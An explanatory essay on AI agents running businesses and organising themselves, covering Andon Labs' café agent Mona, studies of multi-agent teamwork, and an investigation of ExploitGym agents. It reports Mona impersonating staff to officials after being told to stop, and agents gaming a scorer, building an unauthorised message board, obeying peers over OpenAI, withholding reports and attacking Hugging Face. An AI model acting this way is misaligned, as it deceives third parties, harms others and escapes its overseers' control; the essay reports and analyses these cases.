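
Nova News' *Can AI chatbot Mona run a coffee shop?* reports that Andon Labs gave Mona a lease and some capital and told it to run the café profitably. Mona dealt with the permits, drew up a menu and hired two people. One barista, hired after a 30-minute interview with Mona, says the pay is good, but that Mona messages him at all hours of the night, forgets his holiday requests and regularly asks him to buy supplies with his own money. Andon Labs said it would have stepped in if the pay had been poor.

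The café soon attracted 50 to 80 customers a day, many of them presumably curious about the manager. By May it had taken more than $5,700 in sales, according to Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona*, but less than $5,000 remained of a budget of more than $21,000. Some of the money spent must have gone on opening costs, so the figures don't show whether the café can cover its running costs.

Some of the money went on things the café couldn't use. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quotes Andon Labs' account, in which Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café with no stove. When the staff objected, Mona suggested cooking them in the high-speed oven, and the staff replied that the eggs would probably explode. Mona also ordered 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. The baristas put its oddest purchases on a shelf where customers could see them.

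Other failures had less to do with skill. According to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*, Mona wrote to the alcohol licensing department in the name of an Andon Labs employee, expecting officials to answer a human faster. Andon Labs had the formal right to order Mona to stop and did so, but Mona did it again under another colleague's name.

Luna and Mona are managers with unusually wide discretion, and Andon Labs is the entrepreneur because it bears the losses. Fortune (2026) reports that Luna hired two full-time workers for the San Francisco shop, but that Andon Labs formally employs them and guarantees their pay. It also employs the café's workers. If either business fails, Andon Labs will still owe the wages, while the agents will lose nothing they own.

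In *On Running a Real Business*, a page on the Andon Market website, Luna answers someone who asked why it didn't just mine Bitcoin and keep the shop as a hobby. Luna replies that a real business teaches it things that pure computation can't, such as how to deal with suppliers who stop answering. This reads like a statement of entrepreneurial ambition, but Luna wrote it for the shop's own website, 13 days into a job that Andon Labs had given it, and a human manager would probably tell customers something similar. The answer would be stronger evidence of ambition if Andon Labs had offered Luna another job at the same time, with the same resources, and Luna had kept the shop.

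### Whether teams do better than single agents

Seymour Cash's poor record as a manager fits a wider pattern. Imas and colleagues think current AI agents coordinate badly, based on several studies of agents working in teams. In a 2025 study by Cemri and co-authors, teams of language models failed on 41% to 87% of tasks across a range of benchmarks, because agents worked at cross purposes, lost information when they handed work over or failed to check results properly. These failure rates don't by themselves show that teams are worse than single agents, since one agent might fail at the same tasks.

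Kim and co-authors, also in 2025, studied the effect of adding agents. Imas and colleagues report that more agents lowered performance by 39% to 70% on planning tasks where each step depends on the one before. Groups with no coordination made early errors up to 17.2 times worse. If the medicine designer has to choose a molecule, then work out how to make it, then plan a test for it, a second copy can't usefully start on the test until the first has chosen the molecule. A bad choice of molecule would also waste all the later work. Both problems should be much smaller when screening a thousand unrelated molecules.

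Results from 2026 are milder. According to Imas and colleagues, both Ord and the team of Bertalanič and Fortuna find that extra agents help, but with diminishing returns and only about half as much as letting a single agent reason for longer. If longer reasoning raised the medicine designer's success rate by ten percentage points, a comparable investment in extra copies might raise it by about five. A laboratory would do better to give one copy more time, at least until longer reasoning stopped helping.

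Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, said in September 2026 that less than 10% of recent breakthroughs at the frontier came from coordination between agents, and the rest from single agents that could work for a long time. Imas and colleagues add that when OpenAI's researchers train agents together, the agents easily settle into working separately instead of dividing up the task. This evidence puts current agents well below the coordination threshold at which the model by Imas and colleagues produces a giant firm.

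### A message board that nobody authorised

The agents that attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, seemed to have less trouble working together. In July 2026 OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must exploit a particular software weakness and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from each other.

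Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 of the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board the agents had set up themselves. About 700 then took part in the attack. The three came from Redwood Research and METR, which evaluates AI systems. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report.

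Many of the tasks were impossible. ExploitGym estimates that 30% to 40% of its programs can't be exploited through the weakness the agent is supposed to use. An agent with one of these tasks noticed that other agents were using the same store of software packages, and that it could create folders there with names the others could read. It used a folder name to ask for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

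Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. They were reluctant to rely on this method because they believed a scorer would read the record of their work and fail any agent that hadn't used the specified weakness. OpenAI ran no such check, but much of what the agents did next, including the attack, was an attempt to get past it.

### Who gave the orders

The agent that sent the first message on the main board was its leader until another agent arrived about ten hours later. The newcomer had the same task but a much larger budget, so it could work for much longer before its run ended. The first agent gave it a file of notes, and the newcomer started handing out work. It sent hundreds of assignments, about 10% of all those on the board while it was active. Agents that accepted them often passed parts on to others, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had at some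 point received work that originated with it.

About 95% of the agents were copies of a single experimental model, so the leader probably had no special talent, but it did have more time. This case fits Patel's guess that the copy with more time to think would become the manager.

Agents could also become leaders by making discoveries. During the attack, an agent that had made an important breakthrough became one of the main coordinators and assigned others to "lanes", or parts of the work. The earlier leader sent some assignments too, but seemed to lose interest when the attack didn't help with its own plans. Nobody had given any of these agents the right to command, so they had only what Aghion and Tirole call real authority.

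The agents also invented rules for sharing equipment. One agent might "own" a file, and others could call for a hold or veto a plan. Once, an owner stopped responding and its file disappeared. A teammate had a spare copy but hesitated to break the rule that only the owner could replace the file. It looked up what the group had done in a similar case and announced a countdown. When no one objected, it put the copy in place, and the owner thanked it after coming back.

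Other agents used the same rules badly. One announced a risky plan, allowed about 40 seconds for a veto and went ahead when none came. Another found that somebody had overwritten its work despite a hold. After an agent accidentally impersonated a colleague, some began to sign their messages cryptographically. At least 19 had posted keys for this by 13 July.

Very little of this work depended on trade. Wijk and colleagues found a few cases where one agent offered help in return for help, but most agents gave away whatever they discovered. The researchers didn't notice agents leaving the shared work to others while concentrating on their own tasks, which is the problem Alchian and Demsetz thought a supervisor had to solve.

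Some agents risked their own tasks for the group. The leader appointed recruiters to find agents with little budget left and persuade them to try experiments that might ruin their own runs but teach the others something. One agent considering such a request reasoned, "Coordinator assumes sacrificial. We should obey collective." Another called off its experiment after estimating that it had less than a 5% chance of being useful and perhaps more than a 20% chance of ruining its task.

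Nobody told the agents to organise in July, but they may have learned to do so earlier. One researcher noted that their training had included collaboration with other agents in some cases, and OpenAI has said that its agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May. The incident shows that agents can build an organisation without instructions from people, but not that they would do so without that training.

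Wijk and colleagues think the group reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached, however long it ran. But by 13 July the group still hadn't found a general way to fool the scorer, and the researchers couldn't tell how much of the coordination had helped and how much had been a distraction.

This makes the incident easier to reconcile with the studies of smaller teams. Once one agent has made a discovery, hundreds can use it without waiting for each other, which is much easier than planning a long sequence of steps together. Imas and colleagues cite the incident as a breakdown because the agents weren't doing the tasks OpenAI had set. That would matter more to an employer than how well the agents worked together.

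### Why the agents joined the attack

Wijk and colleagues had AI agents read the records of 100 participants that joined during the busiest hour and list every motive each participant expressed.

| Motive for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login credentials | 66 |
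| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to exploit | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

For about 60 of the 100, the main motive was to understand the scorer or get its code. These counts are rough because the investigators didn't have time to check them carefully, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which did the analysis, was one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The investigators also found that it tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about.

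Even so, nothing in the table resembles a wish to escape from OpenAI or work for oneself. The interest in infrastructure and credentials resembles the resource-gathering that Omohundro predicted, but here the goal was to pass a test. One of the investigators called the incident "a major warning shot" in a personal post on the blog Planned Obsolescence. A reader suggested that a system trying very hard to finish its task might simply find it useful to communicate, hide information and influence whoever evaluates it.

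The agents were disobedient but not very independent. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but this rarely stopped them. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Yet agents that ignored OpenAI's limits often respected limits set by other agents. One asked the board for permission to email a researcher and request access to some data, but dropped the idea when another agent vetoed it as social engineering (manipulating a person to get access). Between three and six agents considered telling a human what was going on, but none did.

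This could worry an employer more than a desire for freedom would. A laboratory might train the medicine designer to follow instructions and cooperate with colleagues, then find that it followed its colleagues' instructions over the laboratory's when the two conflicted.

The agents also had little choice about how to live. Each had a task, a score to earn and a limited budget, and nobody offered any of them a business or the freedom to choose its own work. Some accepted experiments that would end their runs, but this seems weak evidence that they didn't value independence, because most of the recruits were close to the end of their budgets and had little left to lose. An agent that expected to run for years might have refused.

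A far more capable agent might not have organised anything. It could have worked out that OpenAI wasn't checking how agents obtained the flag, and submitted the one it had. It would still have cheated, but it would have had no reason to recruit the others or attack Hugging Face.
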